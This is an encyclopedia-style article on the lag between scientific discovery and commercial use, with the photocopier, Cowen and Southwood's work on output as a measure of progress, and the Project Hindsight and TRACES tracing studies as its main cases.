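# Industrial output as a measure of scientific progress, and the delay between discovery and commercial use

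## What is being timed: discovery, invention, first sale and widespread use

The delay between scientific discovery and commercial use is the number of years from when someone establishes a new piece of knowledge to when people buy products that depend on it. Economists, historians of technology and government science agencies have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, partly because governments want to know what their research spending produces and when. People often judge how well science is going by how much firms produce, how fast productivity rises and which new goods go on sale. If products follow discoveries after ten, twenty or fifty years, those measures reflect the science of an earlier generation. Forecasters have also used the delay to predict when a new finding will become profitable, as they did for artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026.

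Published figures for the delay differ considerably, and much of the difference arises because people use the same name for different intervals. It therefore helps to define the terms before comparing the figures.

### Four dates, three delays

A *discovery* is a new piece of knowledge about nature, mathematics or a method. It is dated to its first demonstration or publication, and scientists settle that date through journals and arguments over who was first. The date can be imprecise. According to the philosophical article *Scientific Discovery*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn could date the discovery of oxygen only to between 1774 and 1777, and he regarded discoveries in general as "extended episodes".

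An *invention* is the first conception, or the first working model, of a specific product or process. A year or more can separate the two. Patent offices usually supply the date, because every application is dated. A patent is evidence that someone had an idea, but of little else. The engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg, writing in the 1980s, point out in *An Overview of Innovation* that the overwhelming majority of the inventions on record at the US Patent Office never reached the market.

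*First sale* is the first commercial use of an invention. Economists call this step "innovation", which causes confusion because people ordinarily use the word for almost anything new. Firms hold the evidence of first sale in their order books and shipping records.

*Widespread use* begins when a stated share of possible users has adopted the product. Statisticians choose the share and find the date from surveys or counts of machines. A larger share gives a later date, since a tenth of households owned a telephone before half did. Economists call the spread of a product after its first sale *diffusion*.

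Three delays separate the four dates: from discovery to invention, from invention to first sale, and from first sale to widespread use. A study that covers all three will therefore report a longer delay than one that covers only the time from invention to first sale, even if both are accurate and describe the same product. Few studies cover the whole span, for a historical reason. In *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (2013), the historian Benoît Godin distinguishes two separate sequences in the literature, one from research to product and the other from invention to diffusion. A study that follows only one of them leaves out part of the span.

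### The photocopier

Xerography, the process inside the office photocopier, is a good test case because its history is short and has several plausible start and end dates. A plate made of a photoconductor, a material that conducts electricity only in the light, receives a static charge all over. Light from the original page drains the charge wherever the page is white, which leaves a charge in the shape of the text. Powder of the opposite charge clings to that shape and is then transferred to plain paper, where heat melts it into place.

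Mort (1994), in *Xerography*, dates the discovery of photoconductivity, the oldest ingredient of xerography, to 1873. By the early 1930s experimenters had also made images by dusting powder onto charged insulators. Chester Carlson, a physics graduate who worked in a patent department and never had enough copies of patent specifications, realized that the two effects could be combined. According to Xerox's *The Story of Xerography*, he filed a patent application in October 1937 and made the first xerographic image on 22 October 1938, using a sulfur-coated plate that his assistant charged by rubbing it with a handkerchief.

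More than twenty companies turned down Chester Carlson, the inventor of xerography. In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Ohio, agreed to develop the process, and in 1947 Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper that later became Xerox, licensed it. Haloid put a slow, hand-operated copier on sale in 1949. In the autumn of 1959 it unveiled the 914, which made copies on plain paper at the push of a button, and it shipped the first one to a customer in March 1960.

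In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, the economist John Enos (1962) lists a 13-year interval for xerography, from 1937 to 1950. He dates an invention from the earliest conception of the product "in substantially its commercial form" and ends the interval at the first commercial application or sale. His 1937 date matches Carlson's first patent application, a year before anybody had seen a xerographic image. His 1950 date is a little odd, because Haloid had a machine on the market in 1949. Enos may have used the improved version that History of Information, an online chronology, lists for 1950.

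*From Invention to Commercialization*, by L. Edward Klein, gives two longer counts. Klein directed licensing at the chemical company Monsanto, and in the 1970s he gathered such figures to inform a debate about how long patents should last. One count comes from Battelle, the institute that had developed the process, and runs 22 years, from 1937 to 1959. Enos's count also starts in 1937, so the nine-year difference comes entirely from the end dates. Klein labels Battelle's end date "commercial success", and it is the year the 914 copier was introduced.

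Klein also reports a count by James Bright, who studied how firms manage new technology. Bright started in 1934, when Carlson began his work, three years before the first patent application. He stopped when a year's income from the product covered that year's expenses, which he dated to between 1955 and 1957. Klein calls this "some 20 years", though the dates give 21 to 23. Most customers at that point were using the machine for lithographic printing, because they had found that it made good plates, and not for copying office documents. The office copier that Carlson wanted took about five more years, which brings Bright's total to a quarter of a century.

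| Who counted | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos | 1937, conception | 1950, first sale | 13 |
| Battelle, in Klein | 1937, conception | 1959, commercial success | 22 |
| Bright, in Klein | 1934, Carlson begins work | 1955–57, income covers the year's costs | about 20 |
| Bright, in Klein | 1934, Carlson begins work | about 1960, office copier | about 25 |

Other pairs of dates are just as accurate and as easy to defend. Counting the working demonstration of 1938 as the invention and the hand-operated machine of 1949 as the first sale gives a delay of 11 years, shorter than any figure in the table. Counting from the discovery of photoconductivity to the same machine gives 76 years.

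The dispute over the end date has some substance. Mort, a research fellow at Xerox, argues that the 914 "truly constituted the innovation", because he reserves that word for a product that sells at a profit. The 914 was very different from the 1949 model. According to Myers, in *Xerography*, a skilled operator needed four minutes to make one copy on the 1949 model. The 914 made seven copies a minute for anyone who pressed the button. But Mort's choice depends on hindsight, whereas a first sale can be recorded on the day it happens. In 1952 nobody could have known which later model would count as the real one, and Haloid's own market research for the 914 projected sales of 3,000 machines, when the eventual figure was over 200,000.

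Widespread use is even harder to date, and none of the counts in the table measures it. Klein, describing Bright's eight stages of the process, calls the seventh "widespread adoption" but defines it as the year in which the product breaks even. That depends on the seller's accounts, and a product can break even with a few hundred customers or lose money with millions. The number of copies made is better evidence. Myers estimates that about 20 million copies a year were made worldwide in 1955, most of them typed carbons, then 9.5 billion in 1964 and 550 billion in 1985. These figures clearly show that the copier spread fast after 1960, but they do not give the share of offices that had one, which is needed to date widespread use.

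### Does science come first?

The *linear model* of innovation is a simple version of the idea that each of the four events causes the next. In this model, basic research leads to applied research and development, and these lead to production and diffusion. It was one of the first frameworks for relating science to the economy, but Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, observed that nobody had ever documented its precise source. According to a summary for Godin's seminar on *The Linear Model of Innovation*, the most likely source is W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who turned Joseph Schumpeter's ideas about innovation into a series of stages in the 1940s and 1950s.

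Kline and Rosenberg wanted to drop the model altogether, mainly because it leaves out feedback. In practice, designers revise their work in response to sales figures, users' complaints and failed tests, and problems in the workshop lead to new research. They also think the model starts in the wrong place. On their account, innovation begins with a design, and the designers work mostly with what they and their colleagues already know. The designers look in the literature next, then ask outside experts, and commission new research only when all of that fails. Kline and Rosenberg therefore call the idea that research sets off innovation "wrong most of the time", though they count semiconductors, lasers and genetic engineering as important exceptions. Their favourite counter-example is the bicycle, which inventors built and improved for a century although, when Kline and Rosenberg wrote, nobody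 had an acceptable theory of why a bicycle with a rider stays up.

They propose a "chain-linked" model in place of the line. A central chain still runs from design through production to marketing, but feedback loops connect each step to the earlier ones, and people can draw on the stock of scientific knowledge at any point. Industry also influences science. Edison had to pay a mathematician to analyse the parallel circuit for his lighting system, and Ludwig Prandtl's work on the flow of air over wings led to a new branch of mathematics.

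The history of the photocopier supports critics of the linear model on several points. According to Mort, the photoconductivity of amorphous (glassy) selenium, the material that made the 914 possible, was discovered only in the late 1940s, about a decade after Carlson's invention. Early development went largely by trial and error. Physicists did not clearly measure how charge moves through amorphous selenium until the late 1950s, too late to be of much help with the first machines. By the late 1960s, the copier's commercial success had drawn researchers into the study of disordered solids. Haloid also found the market for lithographic plates by accident. However, a defender of the linear model can fairly point out that Carlson started from published physics and could not have made his invention without the finding of 1873. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) accepts some of the criticisms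 and traces many others to loose readings of the model.

The objection weakens the causal reading of a delay. The interval from 1873 to 1938 is real, but it does not measure how long knowledge took to travel from a laboratory to an inventor, because for much of that time no one was trying to build a copier. Kline and Rosenberg also call it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as a uniform thing that arrives on a precise date, since later improvements often matter more than the original. They cite Enos's earlier work on oil refining, which found that improvements to a new process cut costs by considerably more each year than its first introduction had. A first-sale date is still useful for marking when a crude early version became available, but the economic effect may come much later.

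### Why forecasters want a proxy

A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of another that is hard to measure, as climate scientists use the width of tree rings to estimate rainfall in centuries without rain gauges. Measuring scientific progress requires a proxy because there is no unit of discovery. Counting the papers published in a year gives a trivial result the same weight as a great one, and the importance of a finding may not be clear for decades. The National Science Board (1973), which oversees the US National Science Foundation, sent the president the first results of an effort to build indicators of the state of American science. The ultimate aim was a set of indices that would show where the country's science and technology were strong or weak.

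Industrial output is attractive as a measure of scientific progress because it is recorded in units and prices, and governments already collect the data. It also captures progress that a list of famous inventions would miss. Kline and Rosenberg give the example of electric power. A generating station burned about seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound by the 1960s. Most people would struggle to name a single invention behind that gain, which came from better alloys, hotter boilers, more efficient turbines and many other small changes.

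Industrial output can show what scientists are finding now only if it changes soon after a discovery, or at least after a delay that is the same in every case. But in 1955, seventeen years after Carlson's first xerographic image and with a working copier already on the market, most of the world's copies were still made with carbon paper.

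## Why output figures say little about current discovery

Each year's output draws on discoveries of very different ages, so national statistics don't show what scientists are doing now. If most products reached the market quickly, a slow one like the photocopier would have little effect on the figures.

### Output as a weighted sum

Let D(t) be the amount of discovery in year t, in whatever unit one likes, and let G(t) be the part of that year's growth in output that comes from science. Then

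G(t) = w₀·D(t) + w₁·D(t−1) + w₂·D(t−2) + …

Each weight w is the share of a discovery's total effect that arrives when the discovery reaches that age, and the weights add up to one. Economists call a sum like this a *knowledge stock* when they apply it to past research. The real weights are hard to estimate, but an invented set is enough to show the problem.

Suppose a discovery does nothing for output for ten years, and its effect then arrives evenly over the next twenty. Discovery has long run at 100 units a year, so science also adds 100 units of growth a year. In year 0 the rate of discovery doubles. In year 15 the discoveries adding to growth are 10 to 30 years old, so they date from year −15 to year 5. Only five of those twenty years fall in the faster period, so science adds 125 units of growth, a quarter of the way from 100 to 200. The table shows the growth from science in this case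 and two others.

| Year | Discovery doubles in year 0 | Discovery stops in year 0 | Discovery doubles in year 0 and stops in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 125 | 75 | 125 |
| 20 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 25 | 175 | 25 | 75 |
| 30 | 200 | 0 | 50 |

If scientists stop work in year 0, output is unaffected for ten years. If they instead double their pace and then stop in year 5, output growth is at its highest in year 15, ten years after the last discovery. An output figure of 125 in year 15 could also result from a sixfold rise in discovery in year 4, or from a 25% rise some decades earlier, so a single figure cannot identify the pattern of discovery that produced it.

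A long run of output figures would help if the delay between discovery and commercial use were constant, but it probably varies. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, a survey of measures of scientific progress, describe the lag as "long and variable" and suggest that 2018's output gains might come from things people learned in 2004, or even in 1983. If firms start adopting new ideas faster, output rises for some years with no change in discovery, because the results of several years of science come into use together.

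Cowen and Southwood add that the lag matters less in the modern world, where so many innovations are under way at once that productivity tends to rise steadily. The sum supports this in one case, when discovery runs at a constant rate, because G then equals D and output measures discovery exactly. But output fails as a measure when the rate changes, and people want a measure to detect those changes.

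### Oil, war and railway patents

Much of the growth in output has nothing to do with science. Cowen and Southwood point out that Norway's output per person is typically 20 to 30 per cent higher than Sweden's or Denmark's. All three countries can use the same scientific knowledge, but Norway has more oil.

Economists try to remove such influences with *total factor productivity*, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They calculate it as a remainder, so if output grows by 10 and extra land, labour and capital account for 9, they attribute the remaining 1 to productivity. This remainder is a rough guide to new ideas. A new painkiller that lets more people go to work shows up as extra labour, and a better way of finding oil shows up as extra oil. But measured productivity rises when a consultant teaches a badly run firm old management practices, even though nobody has discovered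 anything.

Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota, raised the possibility that demand for an industry's products leads to its inventions. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he compared about 90,000 American railway patents with railway investment and share prices. The three series rose and fell together for a century. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912.

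Patents generally reached their peaks and troughs one to three years after investment did, whereas they should have come first if inventions had set off the waves of investment. After allowing for the year or two the Patent Office took to grant them, patents and investment moved together. Schmookler repeated the comparison with about 250 of the most important railway inventions, dated to when inventors made them, and settled doubtful dates in favour of the theory that invention leads. Even so, at the low points these inventions lagged behind investment four times and led it three times. Growth in railway output was a better leading indicator, generally peaking one to seven years before investment did. Schmookler argued that busy railways order more equipment, and that inventors push hardest to finish an improvement when the thing they are improving is selling well.

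Schmookler accepted, however, that the pioneering inventions that start an industry must come first, and he thought papermaking might be an industry where major inventions drive investment. He left out improved plants such as hybrid corn, where science might have counted for more. Nelson's survey of earlier work, *The Economics of Invention* (1959), gives science a larger part, because good theory spares the inventor much trial and error and so lowers the cost of inventing. Nelson compares cost and demand to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Even on that account, output is partly a cause of invention, so an observer cannot treat it simply as an effect.

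War and depression also affect output figures. Schmookler attributes American farmers' low investment in machinery in the early 1930s to the depression, and their high investment in the early 1940s to wartime demand and a shortage of labour. He also reports that he and two other economists, Barkev Sanders and Zvi Griliches, had tried to match patents in particular industries with those industries' output per unit of input, and that none of them found a consistent relationship.

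### Discoveries without products, and products without prices

Some great discoveries lead to very little commercial output. Cohen, Lee and Walsh (2021), in *How Innovative Are Innovations?*, give the example of high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, and people expected it to transform power transmission, but manufacturers have not managed to make the materials on a commercial scale. By contrast, the self-service grocery shop and the shipping container had enormous economic effects but needed little new technology.

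Ranking countries' science by their industrial output can put them in the wrong order. In a comment on Siegel (1962), *Scientific Discovery and the Rate of Invention*, Thomas Kuhn observed that at the start of the nineteenth century Britain led Europe in industrial technology, though contemporaries thought it rather backward in science. France led in the sciences but was behind in technology.

Kuhn confined this claim to the period before about 1860, when the electric battery and organic chemistry began to produce results that industry could use fairly quickly. Nelson thought science and invention were already strongly linked in the eighteenth century, and traced James Watt's improved steam engine to Joseph Black's work on latent heat. Kuhn doubted that Watt had needed Black's work. Both agreed that the link is close in modern industry, so their dispute matters less there.

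National accounts also miss much of the value of free products, such as online encyclopedias and published theorems, because they mostly record what people buy. Cowen and Southwood think this omission is small for the internet, because people pay for the phones and connections they use to access it. They cite an estimate that Americans value free internet services at about $106 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of national output. They also note that the omission is not new, since the price of penicillin probably never reflected the number of lives it saved.

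### The price of light

To compare output across years, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If the index leaves out an improvement in quality, real output is understated. For example, if a lamp-maker sells as many lamps as last year at the same price, but each gives twice as much light, a statistician who counts lamps will record no growth.

In the mid-1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured the size of this error for lighting over two centuries. *The trouble with GDP* (2016), a briefing in *The Economist*, recounts that he first tracked the prices of the things people bought to make light, as someone calculating national output would. By that method, the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992. He then priced the light itself, per unit of brightness per hour, and found that its price had fallen steeply.

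British lighting figures show how much the ordinary method can miss. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, found that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. Over the same period, output per person rose 15-fold, while the average person's use of artificial light rose 6,500-fold.

Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) explain in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods* that statistical agencies often add a new product to the consumer price index many years after it goes on sale. By then its price has already fallen a long way, so the index never records the fall. In effect, this adds a second delay to the one between discovery and sale. The index also leaves out gains outside the shop, such as the hours that households no longer spend trimming wicks and cleaning lamps.

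Bresnahan and Gordon suggest asking whether someone with $1,000 would rather spend it from the Sears, Roebuck mail-order catalogue of 1893, at 1893 prices, or from the 1993 catalogue. Official indexes imply that it takes more than ten times the income to live as well in 1993 as in 1893. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most people would say three, five or seven times. If the right answer were five, the official figures would understate growth in real income by about 0.7 per cent a year for a century.

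Output figures can also overstate progress. Bresnahan and Gordon complain that the official index for computers counts every gain in speed and memory as extra output, although more complicated software uses up much of the gain. A constant error would not distort comparisons between periods, so Cowen and Southwood stress that anyone who claims mismeasurement hides recent progress must show that it has got worse, and they don't think anyone has.

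### When better technology lowers measured productivity

A general purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that measured productivity tends to dip in the early years of such a technology for accounting reasons.

In a hypothetical firm, 100 people make 100 units a year. The firm buys new software, and ten of them spend two years rewriting procedures and training colleagues. Output falls to 90 units a year with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by a tenth. The ten people's work is valuable, but the accounts don't count it as output. When they return to their old jobs, the firm makes 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, although part of that gain is a return on the two years of unrecorded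 work. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J. Factory owners who switched to electric power needed a generation to rearrange their buildings around it.

This hidden work has no recorded value, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer its value from share prices. When investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, they attribute part of the excess to unrecorded assets such as trained staff and procedures. They calculate that American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent higher than the official figure at the end of 2004, and 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the difference. In 2018 they found a small but growing effect for artificial intelligence.

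The method depends on share prices being right, so in a stock-market bubble it would overstate firms' hidden capital. Even if the correction is accurate, recent productivity growth still looks weak. Between 2004 and 2017 the gap between the adjusted and official levels of productivity widened by only about 4 per cent, whereas Cowen and Southwood estimate that the productivity slowdown has left American output about 15 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The J-curve may therefore hide some progress for some years, but it probably explains less than half of the slowdown.

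### The case for output

Output is still a good record of what people have gained. Cowen and Southwood compare Leonardo da Vinci's 1485 drawings of a flapping flying machine with the heavy plough, which let farmers work the stiff soils of northern Europe. A panel of judges would probably prefer Leonardo's machine, even though it had no practical use and the plough fed a great many people.

Output figures are also hard to fake. A researcher can split one result into three papers, and a firm can patent trivial inventions, but it is much harder to get millions of customers to pay for something useless. Still, Bresnahan and Gordon mention painkillers that merely recombine old ingredients and win a large share of the market through advertising.

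Over a long enough period, the delay between discovery and commercial use hardly matters. Cowen and Southwood put the rise in productivity since the Industrial Revolution at 25-fold or more, and a twenty-year delay in some of those gains wouldn't change anyone's opinion of modern science. The delay is a problem when judging short periods, especially the present.

### Counting papers, patents and discoveries

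An alternative to industrial output is the volume of scientific publication. It has been growing by 8 to 9 per cent a year, according to an analysis that Cowen and Southwood cite, which means that it doubles about every nine years. They treat this as a measure of the effort people put into science, so the number of papers can grow rapidly even while progress slows.

Patents at least go through an examiner, but Cohen and colleagues report that American manufacturers patent only about half of their product innovations, with the share ranging from 11 per cent in furniture to 72 per cent in medical equipment. A new drug may involve a few patents, while a new computer may involve hundreds. Patent counts can also be delayed. Schmookler found that in the early 1930s an oil-refining patent took about four and a half years to go from application to grant.

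Historians have also drawn up lists of discoveries. Irving Siegel, an economist who worked on patents, warned in 1962 against calculating a "rate" from any such count, because discoveries are not units of the same size. There is no obvious way to weight his three examples, which all involve the speed of light: Albert Michelson's painstaking measurement of it, Hendrik Lorentz's use of it as a limit in his equations for moving objects, and Einstein's use of it to convert mass into energy.

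Siegel also noted that the importance of a discovery changes with time. Patents on stereophonic recording, for example, expired before the public took an interest in stereo. This biases any list of important discoveries against the recent past, because a historian writing in 2004 has had a century to recognise what mattered in 1900 but only a few years to judge 2000. In 2005, Jonathan Huebner charted some 7,200 advances from one such list and found that the number per head of world population was declining. Some of that decline may come from this bias, and some from dividing by population, since the total number kept rising.

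One way to weight discoveries is to ask experts how important they are. In 2018 Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen described in *The Atlantic* a survey in which scientists compared pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own disciplines and chose the more important of each pair. Cowen and Southwood take the results as a sign of a possible decline in quality in at least some fields. Older discoveries have an advantage in these comparisons because other scientists have had longer to build on them. The average wait between a scientific breakthrough and its Nobel Prize has also grown from fifteen years to twenty-five, so a ranking of laureates is about as out of date as output figures.

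### Research effort per unit of progress

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb chose fields where progress has a physical or economic measure and divided the growth in that measure by the number of researchers. Doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yields of corn and soybeans have risen by about 1.5 per cent a year while the number of researchers working on each has grown more than 23-fold. For the whole American economy, progress per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Cowen and Southwood call the four economists' paper perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence that scientific progress is slowing.

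Cowen and Southwood accept the direction of this result but doubt its size. Many people counted as researchers spend their time on teaching and administration. The method also cannot cover new fields, such as how to run a social network, because nobody was studying them in 1960, and researchers may now achieve the most in those fields.

Delay also distorts progress per researcher, because the numerator of that ratio is a measure of output. In the invented example, if the number of researchers doubles in year 0 and each is as good as before, progress per researcher appears to halve at once and does not recover fully until year 30. But if the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, a delay of 10 to 30 years lowers the ratio by a factor of a little over two and then lowers it no further, so delay cannot produce a fall by a factor of 41.

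After reviewing productivity, patents, crop yields, life expectancy and computer chips, Cowen and Southwood conclude that scientific progress has slowed, at least in growth rates and per person, though the totals remain healthy. Several of these series measure output, so their own warning about the lag between discovery and commercial use applies. American total factor productivity grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, then by only about half a per cent a year until 1995. With a delay of 10 to 30 years, the weak growth of 1975 would reflect the discoveries of 1945 to 1965, including the transistor and the structure of DNA. Either the science of those years was less useful than its reputation suggests, or something other than science slowed the economy.

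## Tracing finished products back to the research behind them

In a tracing study, investigators start with a working product, such as a missile or a contraceptive pill, list the pieces of research it drew on, and date each one. They then count the years between each piece of research and the product, so one product yields a set of delays. In the late 1960s the US Defense Department and the National Science Foundation each paid for such a study, and the results seemed to contradict each other.

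### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research and early-stage technology, and by the mid-1960s officials wanted to know what the money had produced. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering answered in *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report of a study directed by an army colonel, Raymond Isenson. His teams examined 20 weapon systems and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes, two sea mines, a howitzer, a transport aircraft, a night-vision scope and a navigation satellite.

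Each team of scientists and engineers compared a system with its predecessor and looked for science or technology that the older system had lacked. For each advance they found, they asked the engineer who had used it where the idea came from. The engineer named a document or a person, and the team then traced where that source had got the idea, continuing until they reached the originator. The teams identified 1,295 contributors this way.

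Their unit was the "event", which began when somebody had a novel idea and ended when a first test, calculation or technical report showed that the idea was feasible. Building a prototype did not count. Some events were discoveries and others inventions of a component or a manufacturing process. Most were small, with a median cost of about $45,000 for work in technology and $60,000 for work in science.

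The teams documented 710 events, and Isenson estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many. They usually had about three months per system. They covered roughly 20 per cent of the likely events for the transport aircraft and over 95 per cent for the sea mines.

Two teams separately traced the research behind the Mark 46 torpedo as a check. One investigated almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 per cent of the events on the shorter one. That is fairly good agreement, though both teams depended on the same surviving records and memories. The team that studied Minuteman II noted that private firms, hoping for future contracts, readily supplied reports of their contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the staff and papers involved.

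### A hundred modest advances

For most of the systems, the teams found 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945, and one or a few of them rarely accounted for much of the improvement. The number depended on how complicated the older system was. Five to seven contributions were enough to produce a howitzer that a helicopter could carry and that fired about 40 per cent further than its predecessor. The step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50.

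Isenson gave every event in a system equal weight. He defended this with the example of a missile's guidance computer, in which the transistor would have been of little value if the capacitors had been large and leaky and the power had come from lead storage batteries. This is a good argument that the computer depended on all these parts, but a weaker one that the events behind them were equally important historically. Engineers without one good capacitor could probably have found another, but they had no comparable substitute for the transistor.

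Even so, a product made of a hundred advances has no single discovery date. The delay for Minuteman II is much longer if measured from the transistor than from an improvement to its motor casing. The same problem applies to Polaris, the first American missile that a submerged submarine could launch, though its first version used surprisingly little new technology. Its ejection system came mainly from pre-1945 methods of launching torpedoes, and part of its shock protection came from the gear that stops aircraft on landing.

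Some of the delays were negative. About 41 per cent of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60 per cent of those behind Minuteman II, happened after development of the missile had begun. Across all the systems, about a third of the new knowledge arrived after the designers needed it. In at least three cases, including Lance, the military started development only after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. The assurances were wrong, apparently because designers had extrapolated too optimistically from earlier systems. These cases do not fit the linear model well, in which research comes first, because the decision to build a product prompted much of the research.

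Engineers on the two sea mines, by contrast, spent years on advanced development, building and testing prototypes before production. The events were spread fairly evenly over time, with no rush after the decision to build.

Forecasters also extrapolated from event counts. *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976), a study of solar power satellites, estimated that such a satellite and its forerunners would need 250 to 500 events. Successor systems had on average started development 13 years after their predecessors, so the survey allowed two generations, or 26 years, and placed the start of development at the beginning of the twenty-first century. The calculation assumes that a generation of technology takes about the same time however much people spend on it. The survey argued that extra effort could not speed up development much, because no single event dominated and the effort would have to go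 in a great many directions at once.

### Nine years for directed research, twenty or more for some of the rest

Hindsight divided basic research into directed research, which sets out to solve a stated problem for someone else, and undirected research, which scientists pursue out of their own curiosity. For directed research, the median time from the scientific event to the use of the result in a weapon's design was nine years. Some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used.

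The nine years end at the design, before first use. The transport aircraft, for example, entered service in October 1964, three and a half years after its development contract, so counting to a working product would add several years.

The figures also rest on few cases. Only 9 per cent of the 710 events, about 64, counted as science, and in 98 per cent of those the scientist was mainly responding to a practical problem. That leaves one or two events for undirected research, which is too few to treat "20 years or more" as a measurement.

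Directed research was put to use quickly partly because engineers were waiting for it. Engineers who could not extract enough information from their radars prompted work on filter theory, which led to much better radars. Noisy torpedo propellers prompted studies of cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and designers used the results to make quieter propellers. In both cases the engineers already had a crude version in service. The nine years were therefore mostly the time it took to improve a working technology once someone had explained it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally new way of doing something: the transistor and its solid-state relatives, and the thermal battery, which stays inert until heat activates it.

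Very little of the delay came before the research started. The median time between having an idea and beginning work on it was a few days, and the average was three to four weeks. Isenson's data on the contributors suggest that a later step was slower. Engineers did their most productive work 10 to 15 years after graduating, and they relied mainly on the science they had learned as undergraduates. Many of the reference books they used most were at least 15 years old. Scientific results spread through publications in 53 per cent of cases and through personal contact in 45 per cent, but for engineering design personal contact accounted for 79 per cent. A finding that reaches a designer through a degree course will be a decade old before it affects a product, even if nothing else delays it. Hindsight did not measure how much of the nine-year delay this explains.

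Over 80 per cent of the events were believed to have found at least three applications besides the systems under study. Each use has its own delay, and a study of 20 systems records only the uses in its sample.

### What the time limit removed

The teams strictly limited how far back they traced each technology. If the older system had used a cruder form of it, they went back only to when that system was developed, generally after 1945. Otherwise, they went back to about 1945. For science, they relaxed the rule and accepted some events from as early as 1935.

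Such a limit causes *truncation*, in which the sample misses long delays because they end after the study's window closes or, in a backward trace, began before it opens. For a missile whose design started in 1960, the longest measurable delay was 25 years for a scientific event and about 15 for a piece of technology. A median of nine years, with a few cases beyond 20, is roughly what one would expect from a window of that size, whether or not longer delays were common.

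The limit also helps explain why 91 per cent of the events were technology. Only about 16 per cent of these drew on science done since 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. The Office warned in its report that nobody can draw valid conclusions from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research, because many of the important events fell outside the window. It added that counting each use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems would have given a total far larger than the number of recent events.

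Chalmers Sherwin, the defence official who had sponsored the project, and Isenson answered the objection in a 1967 article in *Science*. They thought investigators could reach the older science by applying the method in steps, tracing each predecessor in turn. Investigators could also compare a military radio of 1966 directly with one of 1916, but almost every part would differ and the history would be much harder to reconstruct.

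### TRACES

Early results from Hindsight came out in 1966 and alarmed people who depended on public money for basic research. The National Science Foundation, which provides much of that money, commissioned a reply from a research institute at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The reply appeared in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, usually shortened to TRACES.

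The investigators chose five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemist's technique for trapping unstable molecules in a frozen solid). They set no limit on how far back to go, and some traces reached the 1850s. They sorted events into three kinds: non-mission research, done for understanding; mission-oriented research, done with a particular application in mind; and development. About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research. The table gives the share of each kind of research that was complete at three points before the innovation.

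| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events completed | Mission-oriented events completed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Linear interpolation between these points gives a median age of about 25 years for non-mission events and about 15 for mission-oriented events. In both studies, research aimed at a known use reached it roughly a decade sooner than research done out of curiosity, but the studies differed on how much each kind of research had contributed.

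Hindsight's 20-year limit accounts for part of its disagreement with TRACES, and the TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If 70 of 100 events are non-mission and the other 30 follow the mission-oriented timetable, the limit would remove 49 of the 70 and about 11 of the 30. That leaves 21 non-mission events out of 40, which cuts the non-mission share from 70 per cent to a little over 50. This is still far above Hindsight's figure, which was 9 per cent for all of science, nearly all of it directed.

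The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight compared each improved weapon with the one it replaced and counted only the differences, so it left out any science the two shared, such as the nuclear physics used in both Minuteman I and Minuteman II. The TRACES products were new, so all the research behind them counted. TRACES also stopped at each product's first introduction and left out the engineering that follows, while Hindsight continued through development, where much of the engineering takes place.

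The two studies also classified similar work differently. Hindsight counted developing a new material for some function, such as a magnetic ceramic, as technology. A TRACES team could count the same work as non-mission research if the researcher had no particular use in mind, and each team classified its own events without detailed common rules. Both classifications are defensible, and each happened to favour the kind of work that the study's sponsor paid for.

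The economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg criticized Hindsight on different grounds in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), a review of studies that had concluded that demand drives invention. Hindsight had reported that 61 per cent of its events served the requirements of a specific weapon system. Mowery and Rosenberg objected that "need" in such studies is too loose a concept to test anything, since every successful product meets some need, and so would countless products that nobody has managed to make. They also thought Hindsight's 20-year horizon had excluded the scientific work most likely to matter.

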